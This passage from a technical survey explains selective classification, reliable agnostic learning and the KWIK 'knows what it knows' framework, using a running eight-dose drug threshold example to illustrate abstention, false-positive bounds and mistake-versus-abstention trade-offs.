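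A small coefficient is not enough when no hypothesis is correct, because a hypothesis can have nearly the same error rate as f* and still differ from it on many inputs. For example, h_9 makes only one more error in eight than h_4, but the two disagree on five inputs. Wiener and El-Yaniv rule out the worst such cases by assuming a Bernstein condition: a hypothesis whose error rate exceeds that of f* by x may differ from f* on at most a fraction β₁x^β₂ of inputs, where β₁ is at least 1 and β₂ is between 0 and 1. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, LESS is pointwise-competitive and abstains on at most a fraction

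β₁ × (4σ)^β₂ × θ

of inputs. Since σ falls roughly as 1/√m, so does the abstention rate in the best case, β₂ = 1. With a correct hypothesis and a bounded θ, it falls roughly as 1/m. In the example, β₂ can be 1, but h_9 forces β₁ up to 5.

The result covers some of the classes that seemed hopeless before. When the Bernstein condition holds, coverage approaches 100% in two cases. The first is linear classifiers with inputs from a finite mixture of Gaussian distributions. The second is rectangles, if the coordinates are independent and continuous and every rectangle contains at least a fixed share of the inputs, which excludes tiny ones. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv object that the Bernstein condition isn't known to hold for arbitrary classes, and that one common way to establish it requires the class to contain the best of all possible classifiers. That requirement is close to assuming that the class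 contains a correct hypothesis, except for noise in the labels.

Their own algorithm, ILESS, does without the condition. It uses a margin of order 1/m + √(R/m), up to logarithmic factors, where R is the error rate of f*. If θ grows only slowly as r shrinks, the abstention rate is at most of order R + 1/m, again up to logarithmic factors. The first term does not shrink with more data. Two hypotheses can differ only where one of them is wrong, so any hypothesis that is almost as good as f* differs from it on at most about 2R of the inputs, and the disagreement region has a probability of at most about 2Rθ. For h_4, R is 25% and θ is 2, so this bound is 100% and guarantees no coverage at all. (ILESS still ends up with full coverage in the example, since it eventually keeps only h_4.)

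The same analysis bounds the number of queries in active learning, where the learner sees a label only if it asks. The learner can query exactly the inputs on which a selective classifier would abstain. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv prove that a slowly growing θ, a fast drop in abstentions and a large saving in queries are equivalent. But their bound on the number of queries for m inputs is of order Rm, up to logarithmic factors and a small extra term. If the best hypothesis errs on a quarter of inputs, the learner may have to keep querying a fixed share of inputs indefinitely.

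### Testing for agreement

LESS has to check whether all the remaining hypotheses agree on an input, and there may be infinitely many of them. Wiener and El-Yaniv reduce this check to two searches. The learner finds the hypothesis with the lowest training error, then the one with the lowest training error among those that give the input the opposite label. Wiener and El-Yaniv call the difference between the two errors the disbelief index, and the learner abstains if it is within the margin.

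Computed from the true error rates, the index is 3/8 on input 1, 2/8 on input 2 and 1/8 on each of the other six. Unlike distance from the boundary, it ranks the toxic doses among the least safe inputs to answer, but it gives the same value to inputs 3, 4, 5 and 6, where h_4 is right.

With a correct hypothesis, the test is easy for linear classifiers. The learner adds the new input to its examples, once with each label, and checks whether a straight boundary can still separate the two classes. If both versions are separable, it abstains. Without a correct hypothesis, the learner has to find the linear classifier with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard in general and can be hard even to approximate well. When inputs are uniform on a sphere, some approximate algorithms run in polynomial time for a fixed accuracy, but Wiener and El-Yaniv note that this distribution is also among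 the worst for coverage, unless all boundaries pass through the centre.

Their practical version uses support vector machines, a standard method for fitting a boundary. To force a label on an input, they add the input with that label to the training data and give it ten times the weight of all other examples combined. They repeat this on 11 resampled training sets and take the median index. They compared this method with abstaining near the boundary on six medical data sets, using 100 training examples from each. With linear boundaries, the new method had a better trade-off between errors and coverage on five data sets and was indistinguishable from the older one on the sixth. On the Pima data set, the older method's error rate never fell below 8% at any coverage, while the new method's approached zero as it abstained more. However, the practical version is a heuristic, and the proof of pointwise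 competitiveness does not apply to it.

Two recent papers study narrower versions of the problem. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) applies the version-space rule only to the last stage of a classifier, which turns a learned representation of the input into a label. The learner answers if the labels it has queried and a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change allow only one label. This again assumes that some classifier within the limit is correct, and the learner must redo the calculation whenever the representation changes. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces* (2025) considers linear rules under assumptions about the distribution of inputs, and notes that few studies of selective classification cover the case where every pair of classifier and selector makes some errors.

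### Queries that reveal more than a label

Hopkins and colleagues restore coverage in another way, by letting the learner make comparison queries. A linear classifier gives each input a score and labels it by the sign of that score. In a comparison query, the learner asks which of two inputs has the higher score. If the lower-scoring input is positive, the other must be too, so the learner can draw conclusions about inputs that labels alone would leave undecided.

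For inputs spread evenly over a ball, this reduces the number of examples needed for reliable learning from order (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) to order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. An ordinary learner that must always answer needs about as many. If the learner can also choose which inputs to ask about, it needs only about d log²(1/ε) queries. Similar results hold for a broad range of other distributions. Label queries alone achieve nothing comparable, even if the learner can choose any input.

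All of this depends on some linear classifier being correct. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) describes inference from such queries as difficult when the true labels can follow any rule, although earlier work had some success with comparisons. The eight-point example shows the difficulty. If dose 6 is safe and effective and dose 7 has a higher score, the learner concludes that dose 7 is also safe and effective, the same mistake h_4 makes.

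## Bounding one kind of error without assuming a correct hypothesis

With enough data, the selective classifier LESS approves the toxic doses in the eight-point example, because its guarantee covers only the inputs that the best hypothesis gets right. A learner can have a stronger guarantee if only one kind of error is serious. For example, a spam filter does little harm by letting an advertisement through but may do a lot by discarding an important email. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, 2009) studies learners that almost never make the serious error, whatever the true labels are.

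### A benchmark without false positives

A false positive is an answer of 1 where the true label is 0, and a false negative is an answer of 0 where the true label is 1. Let FP(h) and FN(h) be the shares of all inputs on which a rule h makes these errors, so that they add up to its error rate. Kalai and colleagues call a rule positive-reliable if it makes no false positives. A positive-reliable learner receives random labelled examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule h with

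FP(h) ≤ ε and FN(h) ≤ opt + ε,

where opt is the lowest false negative rate of any positive-reliable hypothesis in the class. Negative-reliable learning exchanges the two kinds of error.

Each input can have the label 1 with any probability, and the rule h doesn't have to belong to the class. Ordinary agnostic learning also allows both, but it compares the learner with the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors overall, and that hypothesis may make many false positives. A positive-reliable learner is compared only with hypotheses that make no false positives. Kalai and colleagues assume that the class contains the rule "always 0", so at least one such hypothesis exists.

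In the drug example, where the true label is 1 only for doses 4, 5 and 6, a false positive means approving a dose that is toxic or ineffective. The thresholds h_1 to h_8 all approve dose 8, which is toxic, so only h_9, which always predicts 0, is positive-reliable. It misses all three good doses, so opt is 37.5%.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 how to minimise one error rate while keeping the other below a limit when the probabilities are known. The learner answers 1 wherever the ratio of the two labels' likelihoods is above some threshold. Learning such a rule from examples is harder. Kalai and colleagues note that the optimisation problem is computationally intractable for most classes of interest, and they look for classes where it is tractable.

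### Making false positives expensive by relabelling

The main tool converts any ordinary agnostic learner into a positive-reliable one. It relabels each positive example as negative with probability 1/2 − ε/4 and leaves the negative examples unchanged. It then runs the agnostic learner on the altered data, requiring an error rate within ε²/2 of the best hypothesis's. For ε = 0.1, about 47.5% of the positive examples are relabelled, and the error rate must be within 0.005 of the best.

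To see why this works, let p be the share of inputs whose original label is 1, and consider the error rate of some rule g on the altered data. There are three contributions:

- On the original negatives, g errs exactly where it did before, which contributes FP(g).
- On the positives that g answers with 1, a share p − FN(g), it now errs whenever the label has changed, with probability 1/2 − ε/4.
- On the positives that g answers with 0, a share FN(g), it errs whenever the label has stayed the same, with probability 1/2 + ε/4.

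The altered error rate is therefore

FP(g) + (1/2 − ε/4) p + (ε/2) FN(g).

The middle term is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect the choice. A false positive counts fully, while a false negative counts only ε/2. This is because the altered label on a positive input is almost a coin toss, so answering 0 is nearly as good as answering 1. With ε = 0.1, one false positive counts as much as 20 false negatives.

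The guarantee follows in two lines. Let c be the best positive-reliable hypothesis, so FP(c) = 0 and FN(c) = opt. The agnostic learner returns a rule h whose altered error rate is at most that of c plus ε²/2. After removing the common middle term from both sides, this says

FP(h) + (ε/2) FN(h) ≤ (ε/2) opt + ε²/2.

Both terms on the left are nonnegative. Dropping the second gives FP(h) ≤ (ε/2)(opt + ε), which is at most ε. Dropping the first and dividing by ε/2 gives FN(h) ≤ opt + ε.

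For the nine thresholds with ε = 0.1, relabelling changes which hypothesis looks best:

| Threshold | False positives | False negatives | Original error rate | Error rate after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_3 | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 55.3% |
| h_4 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 42.8% |
| h_5 | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 43.4% |
| h_8 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 32.2% |
| h_9 | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 19.7% |

Relabelling amounts to penalizing false positives heavily. A heavy penalty did not help the algorithm of Neu and Zhivotovskiy, whose benchmark could not abstain. Here, however, the class contains the rule "always 0", which has no false positives and incurs a loss of only ε/2 for each positive it misses, so no rule with many false positives can come close to its total loss.

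The learner has to relabel slightly less than half of the positives. If it relabelled exactly half, the false negatives would drop out of the formula, and it could do no better than always answering 0. The surplus of ε/4 is a weak signal, so the agnostic learner has to be very accurate. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as the inverse square of the accuracy, so an accuracy of 0.005 instead of 0.1 takes about 400 times as many.

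With only nine thresholds, the learner can use a much simpler method. It discards every threshold that makes a false positive on the examples and keeps the remaining one with the fewest false negatives. A single example of dose 8 with the label 0 then leaves only h_9. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, use the same idea for disjunctions, which answer 1 if at least one condition on a list holds. The learner ignores the positive examples, starts with every possible condition on the list, and crosses out those that hold for some negative example.

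The relabelling method is useful for larger classes that would take too long to search exhaustively. Because it changes labels but not inputs, it also works with agnostic learners that need a particular distribution of inputs. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, list cruder methods for standard classifiers, such as giving negative examples more weight or answering 1 only where the classifier is most confident. In the drug example, distance from the boundary would again be a poor measure of confidence.

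### Avoiding both kinds of error

A learner that must always answer cannot avoid both kinds of error unless some hypothesis is correct. Kalai and colleagues let it abstain by answering "?". A fully reliable classifier combines a hypothesis c₊ that makes no false positives with a hypothesis c₋ that makes no false negatives. It gives their shared answer where they agree and abstains where they differ. Its answers are always correct because c₊ is never wrong when it answers 1 and c₋ is never wrong when it answers 0.

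To learn such a pair, the algorithm runs a positive-reliable and a negative-reliable learner, each with ε/4 in place of ε, and answers only where the resulting rules h₊ and h₋ agree. Its false positives are therefore false positives of h₊, and its false negatives are false negatives of h₋. Each kind of error occurs on at most ε/4 of inputs, so the total error rate is at most ε/2. Wherever h₊ and h₋ differ, one of them is wrong, so their two error rates together limit how often the algorithm abstains. Kalai and colleagues use this to prove that it abstains on at most a fraction ε more of the inputs than the best fully reliable pair.

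For the drug example, c₊ has to be h_9. A threshold without false negatives must answer 1 on inputs 4, 5 and 6, and the best such threshold is h_4. The two agree only on inputs 1 to 3, where both answer 0. The best fully reliable classifier therefore abstains on five of the eight inputs, and its coverage is 37.5%.

Unlike LESS, the fully reliable learner keeps its errors within ε no matter how much data it sees. The tradeoff is that it never learns to approve a dose.

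### When the guarantee is worth having

The bound on false positives always holds, but the bound on false negatives can become uninformative. In the drug example, it guarantees only that the learner misses at most 37.5% + ε of all inputs, when only 37.5% of inputs are positive. Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis (2024) note in *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* that if no hypothesis avoids false positives, the learner can label every input negative.

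Whether this happens depends more on where the best hypothesis errs than on how often. Suppose first that doses 4 to 7 are good and only dose 8 is toxic. The best threshold, h_4, is wrong on one input in eight. But every threshold except h_9 approves dose 8, so the best pair is again h_9 and h_4, with a coverage of 37.5%. Now suppose instead that doses 4, 6, 7 and 8 are good and dose 5 is ineffective. The best thresholds are again wrong on one input in eight. But h_6 makes no false positives and misses only dose 4, while h_4 makes no false negatives and wrongly approves only dose 5. The pair answers 0 on inputs 1 to 3, answers 1 on 6 to 8 and abstains on 4 and 5. It makes no errors, and its coverage is 75%. Coverage is higher here because the exceptions lie next to the boundary, where a more cautious threshold can avoid them.

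A richer class also helps. Adding hypotheses can lower opt but never raise it, because the positive-reliable ones already in the class remain available. In selective classification, by contrast, a larger class means more disagreement and so more abstention. However, a richer class requires more data and computing time.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a spam filter in the form of a DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula, which answers 1 if an input fits at least one of several descriptions. One description might require the words "Nigeria", "bank", "transaction" and "million" to appear together. The filter needs some descriptions that fit no legitimate email, each of which lets it catch more spam, but it doesn't need a complete account of what spam is.

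Random noise is a more serious problem. If doses 4, 6, 7 and 8 are good but 1% of the labels are wrong at random, every dose is sometimes labelled 0, so any rule that ever answers 1 makes some false positives. The only positive-reliable threshold is then "always 0", the only negative-reliable one is "always 1", and the best fully reliable pair abstains on everything. The relabelling method may still do better than the definition of positive-reliable learning guarantees. With ε = 0.1, the threshold with the lowest error rate on the altered data is still h_6, because its few false positives add less to that rate than missing the three good doses it labels 1.

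Kalai and colleagues define a tolerant version for such cases. The user sets limits τ₊ on the rate of false positives and τ₋ on the rate of false negatives. The benchmark is the most accurate pair within these limits in which c₊ answers 1 only where c₋ does too. A pair's accuracy is the share of inputs it answers correctly. The learner may exceed each limit by up to ε and be up to ε less accurate than the benchmark. In the noisy case, setting both limits to 0.5% restores the pair h_6 and h_4 and its 75% coverage.

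Tolerance doesn't help in the original drug example. With τ₋ = 0, the best accuracy stays at 37.5% for any τ₊ below 25%. At 25%, the best pair is h_4 with itself, which never abstains and approves both toxic doses.

### How hard reliable learning is

Relabelling shows that reliable learning is computationally no harder than agnostic learning. It is also no easier than learning in the realizable case. If some hypothesis is correct, that hypothesis makes no errors of either kind, so a positive-reliable learner must find a rule whose false positive and false negative rates are each at most ε.

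There is evidence that reliable learning lies strictly between the two. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of chosen bits are 1. Kalai and Kanade show that parities are efficiently learnable in the reliable model, whereas several cryptographic systems rely on the assumption that noisy parities are hard to learn.

Conjunctions, by contrast, answer 1 only if every condition on a list holds, and they are easy to learn when one of them is correct. But Kalai and Kanade point out that a reliable learner for conjunctions would also make it possible to learn DNF formulas in the realizable case under any distribution of inputs, which has been an open problem for decades. Each description in a correct DNF formula is a conjunction without false positives, and if there are s descriptions, at least one covers at least 1/s of the positives. A reliable learner could therefore find rules about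 as good, one after another. Existing algorithms are much slower. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) lists several that take time proportional to 2^s, even though they can ask for the labels of inputs they choose. *Hardness of Improper One-Sided Learning of Conjunctions for All Uniformly Falsifiable CSPs* (Durgin and Juba, 2019) adds that a one-sided learner for conjunctions would also provide ways to certify that random constraint problems from a large family have no solution.

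Under the uniform distribution, Kalai and colleagues learn DNF formulas positive-reliably in time polynomial in the number of variables, the number of terms s and 1/ε. Their learner can also ask for the label of any input. It builds its rule in s ln(2/ε) rounds, or about 30 for ten terms and ε = 0.1. In each round, it uses an agnostic learner to find a small decision tree that has few false positives and covers many of the inputs not yet covered. It replaces the labels of the covered inputs with coin tosses, on which all rules do equally well, so that the agnostic learner concentrates on the remaining inputs. The final rule answers 1 if any of the trees does.

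This works because the error bound is one-sided. Later trees can identify positives that an earlier tree missed, and the total number of false positives stays small if each tree makes very few. Ordinary agnostic learning has to balance the two kinds of error, and no efficient method for DNF formulas was known when Kalai and colleagues wrote. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) still lists as open whether a learner with quantum examples could agnostically learn DNF formulas efficiently.

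A halfspace answers 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. A halfspace sandwich answers 1 in one slice of a ball and 0 in another, and abstains in between. Kalai and colleagues give an algorithm that learns halfspace sandwiches for any tolerated error rates in time n^O(1/ε²), when inputs are spread evenly over a ball in n dimensions. This time is polynomial in n for a fixed ε, but grows exponentially as ε shrinks. The algorithm fits two polynomials, one for each boundary, by solving a linear program whose constraints limit the error rates to the tolerated levels and keep the two boundaries from crossing much.

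A majority function answers 1 if most of a chosen set of yes/no variables are "yes". Kanade and Thaler's algorithm learns these functions fully reliably in time 2^Õ(√n) under any distribution of inputs, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. No agnostic algorithm known at the time ran in less than exponential time in n, so their result was the first indication that fully reliable learning may be easier than agnostic learning.

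The improvement comes from a weaker requirement on polynomials. A common method for agnostic learning approximates each hypothesis by a polynomial that stays close to 1 on positive inputs and −1 on negative ones. For positive reliability, the polynomial must still stay close to −1 on negative inputs, but it can rise any distance above 1 on positive ones. For majorities, a degree of about √n is enough. The learner finds a polynomial that is close to −1 on every negative example and has the smallest total shortfall below 1 on the positive ones.

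When the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, agnostic learning of halfspaces takes time d^O(1/ε²), and there is strong evidence that this is the best possible. Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis found a reliable learner whose running time depends on d only as d^O(log(1/α)) or d^O(log(1/ε)), whichever is smaller, where α is the probability of the less common answer of the best reliable halfspace. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from 100 to at most 2.3. The running time also contains a factor that does not depend on d but grows quickly as ε shrinks.

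The best reliable halfspace makes no false positives, so every example labeled 0 lies on its negative side. Positive examples can lie on either side, so the learner relies on the negative ones. It starts with a random boundary and checks whether any negative examples lie on the positive side. If they do, it computes averages of low-degree polynomials over those examples, which hint at which way to turn the boundary. A single hint may be wrong, so the learner repeats the whole search many times and keeps a boundary that passes the check.

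The dependence on α is probably unavoidable. Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis construct labels for which every polynomial of degree up to order log(1/α) has the same average on the positive examples as on the negative ones. They use this to prove a lower bound of d^Ω(log(1/α)) for statistical-query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data, as most known methods do.

**Unions of halfspaces.** *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends this to rules that combine k halfspaces. It shows how to learn unions positive-reliably and intersections negative-reliably, with a running time that depends on d as d^O(log(k/ε)). The inputs no longer have to be Gaussian, as long as events that are rare under a Gaussian distribution remain rare. The proof for intersections uses the same asymmetry in reverse. The best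 intersection without false negatives answers 1 on every positive example, so it agrees with all the positive labels, and the learner needs only a method that learns from positive examples alone.

*Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (Goel, Kanade and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to numerical outputs, using rectified linear units (ReLUs), the functions max(0, w·x) from which many neural networks are built. Its example is a newspaper that rejects comments below a certain quality and ranks the rest by score. The learner must rarely give a positive score where the true score is 0, and on the other inputs its loss must be close to that of the best ReLU without such errors. For inputs of length 1 in n dimensions, with any distribution and any labels, this takes time 2^O(1/ε) × n^O(1), where ε is the allowed error. If the inputs are strings of 0s and 1s instead, an algorithm whose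 running time is polynomial in n for every fixed ε could also learn sparse parities with noise, which most researchers consider very hard.

### How much "reliable" promises

A reliable learner limits its false positive rate to ε, not to zero. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee permits 100,000 false positives in a million inputs. Lowering the limit to one in a million by relabelling would require an agnostic learner accurate to 5 × 10⁻¹³, and even then the guarantee could fail with probability δ.

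The false positive rate is also measured on the distribution that produced the training examples. Suppose doses 4 to 7 are good, dose 8 is toxic, and only one prescription in a million is for dose 8. A learner with 100,000 examples has about a 90% chance of never seeing dose 8. In that case, if it discards the thresholds with observed false positives and keeps the one with the fewest misses, it will choose h_4. This threshold satisfies the guarantee for any ε of at least one in a million. If doctors later prescribe dose 8 to one patient in ten, h_4 will approve it every time, and the false positive rate will rise to 10%.

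The guarantee for reliable learning assumes that training and later inputs come from the same distribution. Kalai and Kanade nevertheless prove that reliable learning is computationally equivalent to a model in which later inputs can come from any distribution and the learner may abstain.

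## Learners that must be right whenever they answer

When a learner's own decisions determine which inputs it sees next, no fixed distribution describes the data. A robot that avoids a corridor collects no examples from it, but a small change of route can take it there. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework for such cases. A KWIK learner must be accurate on every input it answers, however rare, even when an adversary chooses the inputs.

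### The rules of a run

The learner is given a hypothesis class H, a required accuracy ε and a permitted failure probability δ. An adversary picks the true function from H, so the setting is realizable. In each round the adversary picks an input, and the learner either answers or abstains. The run fails if even one answer differs from the true output y by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. However long the run lasts, the learner may abstain at most B(ε, δ) times. Ideally this bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

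The learner gets feedback only when it abstains. In the simplest version, it then sees the required answer, y. In noisy versions, it sees y plus a random error that averages zero, or, if y is a probability, the result of one coin toss that comes up 1 with probability y. For a fair coin, the learner has to answer 0.5 rather than predict the next toss, so it can succeed even with coin-flip labels, which no ordinary classifier can predict reliably.

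Li and colleagues place KWIK between two older models. KWIK requires accurate answers, as does PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which the learner trains on labelled random examples and then answers without further labels. As in Littlestone's mistake-bound model, an adversary chooses the inputs, but KWIK limits the number of abstentions instead of the number of mistakes.

### Known and unknown states

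The idea came from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment with many states. An algorithm called Rmax estimates, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. It treats an estimate as known only once the agent has made enough observations to guarantee its accuracy. Rmax steers the agent towards states whose estimates are still unknown, which gives a polynomial bound on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is far from optimal. Li and colleagues wanted to identify the properties a learner must have for such an argument to work.

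They use a small navigation task to show why a good guess is not enough. An agent repeatedly travels through a graph from start to finish. Each edge has three features, each 0 or 1, and crossing it costs the sum of its features weighted by w = [1, 2, 0]. The agent knows the graph and the features but not w, and it sees the cost of an edge only on crossing it. All three paths contain four edges with the features [1, 1, 1], and they differ in the rest:

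| Path | Remaining edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

Suppose the agent starts with the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It sees that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The guess w = [1, 1, 1] fits both observations, and under that guess the middle path has the lowest cost. The agent therefore takes the middle path forever and never sees the data that would correct the guess.

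A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the ones it has seen. Since [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], the edge with that vector must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever w is, so the bottom path costs 14. But no linear combination of the two observed vectors gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner abstains on that edge. The agent provisionally assumes the unknown cost is zero and tries the top path. It observes that the cost is zero, which determines w, and from then on it takes the best path.

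Each time the agent takes a suboptimal path, it learns the cost of a feature vector that is linearly independent of those it has already seen. With d features there can be at most d such vectors, so the agent takes a suboptimal path at most d times. For the same reason, a learner can predict any noise-free linear function of d variables while abstaining at most d times.

When the learner abstains here, the agent explores instead of handing the decision to a person. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is one expensive trip. When a single step can do irreparable harm, this optimism about the unknown is dangerous, and the agent needs a safer source of information, such as a mentor.

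### Algorithms and their bounds

If the set X of inputs is finite and there is no noise, the learner can memorise the labels. It abstains the first time it sees each input and repeats the label afterwards, so it abstains at most |X| times.

The enumeration algorithm answers only where the whole version space agrees. The perfect learner of El-Yaniv and Wiener follows the same rule, but here the inputs are adversarial. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis from the class H and never the correct one, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

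Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another particular regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups to memorise but only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so enumeration abstains at most 89 times.

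For the nine thresholds on eight points, both methods have a bound of 8, and an adversary can force all eight abstentions by presenting the inputs 1 to 8 in order and labeling each one 0. On input 1, only h_1 disagrees with the others, so the label removes only h_1. The label on input 2 removes h_2 in the same way, and so on until only h_9 is left.

Noise makes abstentions more numerous even for the simplest problem, which is to estimate the probability that a biased coin comes up heads. The learner abstains for a fixed number of tosses and then always answers with the observed frequency of heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value, the number of abstentions it needs is

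B(ε, δ) = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 50 × ln 40, or 185 abstentions after rounding up. For ε = 0.01 and the same δ, it is 18,445.

For linear functions with noisy outputs, the bound rises from d to the order of d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm, which Strehl and Littman published earlier, estimates the weights by least squares. It answers only if enough earlier samples are close to the current input and suitable for a least-squares estimate. With three variables and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is 270,000, compared with three abstentions when there is no noise. Part of the increase arises because the adversary can react to the learner's answers. Balsubramani cites a bound of order d/ε², or 300 in this example, against a weaker adversary that must fix its inputs in advance.

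Li and colleagues knew of no general way to adapt a noise-free algorithm to noise. In one of their examples, each input is a point in the plane, and the learner must predict its distance from a fixed unknown point. Without noise, three abstentions are enough. The first distance places the unknown point on a circle, the second usually leaves two candidates where two circles cross, and a third, from an input not in line with the first two, identifies the right one. After two abstentions, the learner can answer for any input on the line through the first two, because each point on that line is equally far from both candidates. No bound was known for the noisy version when the paper appeared.

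### Combining several learners

A designer may have several candidate classes and not know which one contains the truth. The union algorithm runs a KWIK learner for each of the k classes. It abstains if any learner abstains or if two give different answers, and it then discards every learner whose answer was wrong. Each abstention either comes from an individual learner's abstention or removes at least one learner, so the total number of abstentions is at most the sum of the individual bounds plus k − 1.

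For example, suppose the output is either a linear function of x or the distance from x to an unknown number c. Each class alone needs two abstentions. The union learner abstains on the inputs 2 and 8 and receives the outputs 2 and 4. The only distance function that fits these outputs has c = 4, and the only linear function that fits them is x/3 + 4/3. On the input 1 these functions give 3 and 5/3, so the union learner abstains again. It receives the output 3, discards the linear learner and never abstains again, for a total of three abstentions where the bound allows five.

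When observations are noisy, one observed output is not enough to tell which learner is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore run each learner with the stricter accuracy ε/4. When two learners differ by at most ε, the algorithm answers with their average, which is accurate enough because one learner is within ε/4 of the truth and the average is within ε/2 of that learner. When they differ by more, the algorithm abstains and adds each learner's squared error to a running total for that learner. After enough disagreements, it discards the learner with the larger total. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm may need 3,276 such disagreements to discard one of two learners, in addition to the learners' own abstentions.

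A simpler combination splits the inputs into separate regions and runs one learner in each. This recovers the core of Rmax, with one coin-learning problem for each combination of state, action and next state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 of these problems. To keep the overall failure probability at 0.05, each learner must fail with probability at most 0.05/400. Each learner needs 485 abstentions for ε = 0.1, so the total is at most 194,000. Li and colleagues also combine learners in up to four levels to handle states described by several variables, including when the agent must discover which variables affect which.

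### What certainty costs even with a correct hypothesis

A KWIK learner for noise-free classification is easy to convert into a learner that makes a limited number of mistakes. The new learner guesses wherever the KWIK learner would abstain, then sees the true label as before. Only these guesses can be wrong, so if the KWIK learner abstains at most B times, the new learner makes at most B mistakes.

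The reverse conversion, from a learner that may err to a KWIK learner, can turn a few mistakes into exponentially many abstentions. The simplest example is the class in which each hypothesis labels a single input 1, which was already hard for reliable learners with random data. Suppose the inputs are the 2^n strings of n bits and the adversary presents the input labeled 1 last. A learner that may err makes one mistake, but a KWIK learner abstains 2^n − 1 times, or 1,048,575 times for n = 20. Balsubramani likens this to a brute-force search.

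Conjunctions have the same weakness. Li and colleagues state that a conjunction over n variables can be learned with at most n + 1 mistakes, but may require on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions when no mistakes are allowed. The learner that achieves the mistake bound answers 0 until it meets its first positive example. It then lists the variables that are true in that example and answers 1 only when every listed variable is true. From then on it can err only on positive examples, and each error removes at least one variable from the list.

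The exponential number arises when the variables are arranged in n/2 pairs and the adversary presents only the 2^(n/2) inputs in which exactly one variable of each pair is true. Among these inputs, the conjunction of any one input's n/2 true variables accepts only that input, so the learner is again searching for a single exception. With 40 variables, a learner that may err makes at most 41 mistakes, whereas one that must be certain may abstain more than a million times.

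For thresholds the gap is smaller but still exponential in the number of mistakes. Nine thresholds require three mistakes or eight abstentions, and 1,024 thresholds require ten mistakes or 1,023 abstentions. Montasser notes that even intervals on a continuous line cannot be learned with abstention against fully adversarial inputs.

### Permitting a few mistakes

A learner that may be wrong just once can avoid many of these abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, allow at most k mistakes and try to minimise the number of abstentions. Their learner sees the true label after every round. This makes no difference when k = 0, because the learner then answers only when the whole version space agrees, and the label tells it nothing new. When k > 0, the learner needs the labels to find out when it has made a mistake.

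For k = 1, the learner counts how many remaining hypotheses give each label. If fewer than √|H| give the minority label, it answers with the majority label. Otherwise it abstains. Each abstention then removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves only the minority, fewer than √|H| hypotheses, so enumeration needs fewer than √|H| further abstentions. For 10,000 hypotheses, allowing one mistake reduces the bound from 9,999 abstentions to 200.

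Sayedi and colleagues improve this to about √(2|H|), or 141, by adjusting the cutoff as hypotheses drop out. They connect the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. With one egg, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, much as enumeration may remove one hypothesis at a time. With two eggs and 100 floors, 14 drops are enough. The first egg is dropped from floor 14, then 27, then 39, with each step one floor shorter than the last. If it breaks, the second egg tests the floors in between one by one. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake, and k mistakes correspond to k + 1 eggs, because breaking the last egg does no harm if it ends the search.

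In general, k mistakes reduce the number of abstentions to at most

(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)).

For 10,000 hypotheses, the number of abstentions is about 65 if the learner is allowed two mistakes and 40 if it is allowed three. If it is allowed 13, it never needs to abstain, because it can always follow the majority of the remaining hypotheses.

This algorithm has to count hypotheses, which is impractical when there are exponentially many. Sayedi and colleagues therefore give a fast method for disjunctions. (Swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs and labels turns these into conjunctions.) The learner sorts the n variables into those in the disjunction, those not in it, and those it is unsure about. If the variables it is sure about do not determine the label, it counts the unsure ones that are true in the current input. If there are at least two, it answers 1, and a mistake shows that none of them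 is in the disjunction. If there is only one, it abstains, and the label shows whether that variable is in the disjunction.

A mistake therefore settles at least two variables and an abstention settles one, so twice the number of mistakes plus the number of abstentions is at most n. With 40 variables, the learner can make at most 20 mistakes, and each mistake it avoids allows at most two more abstentions. A learner that always answers can make 40 mistakes in the worst case.

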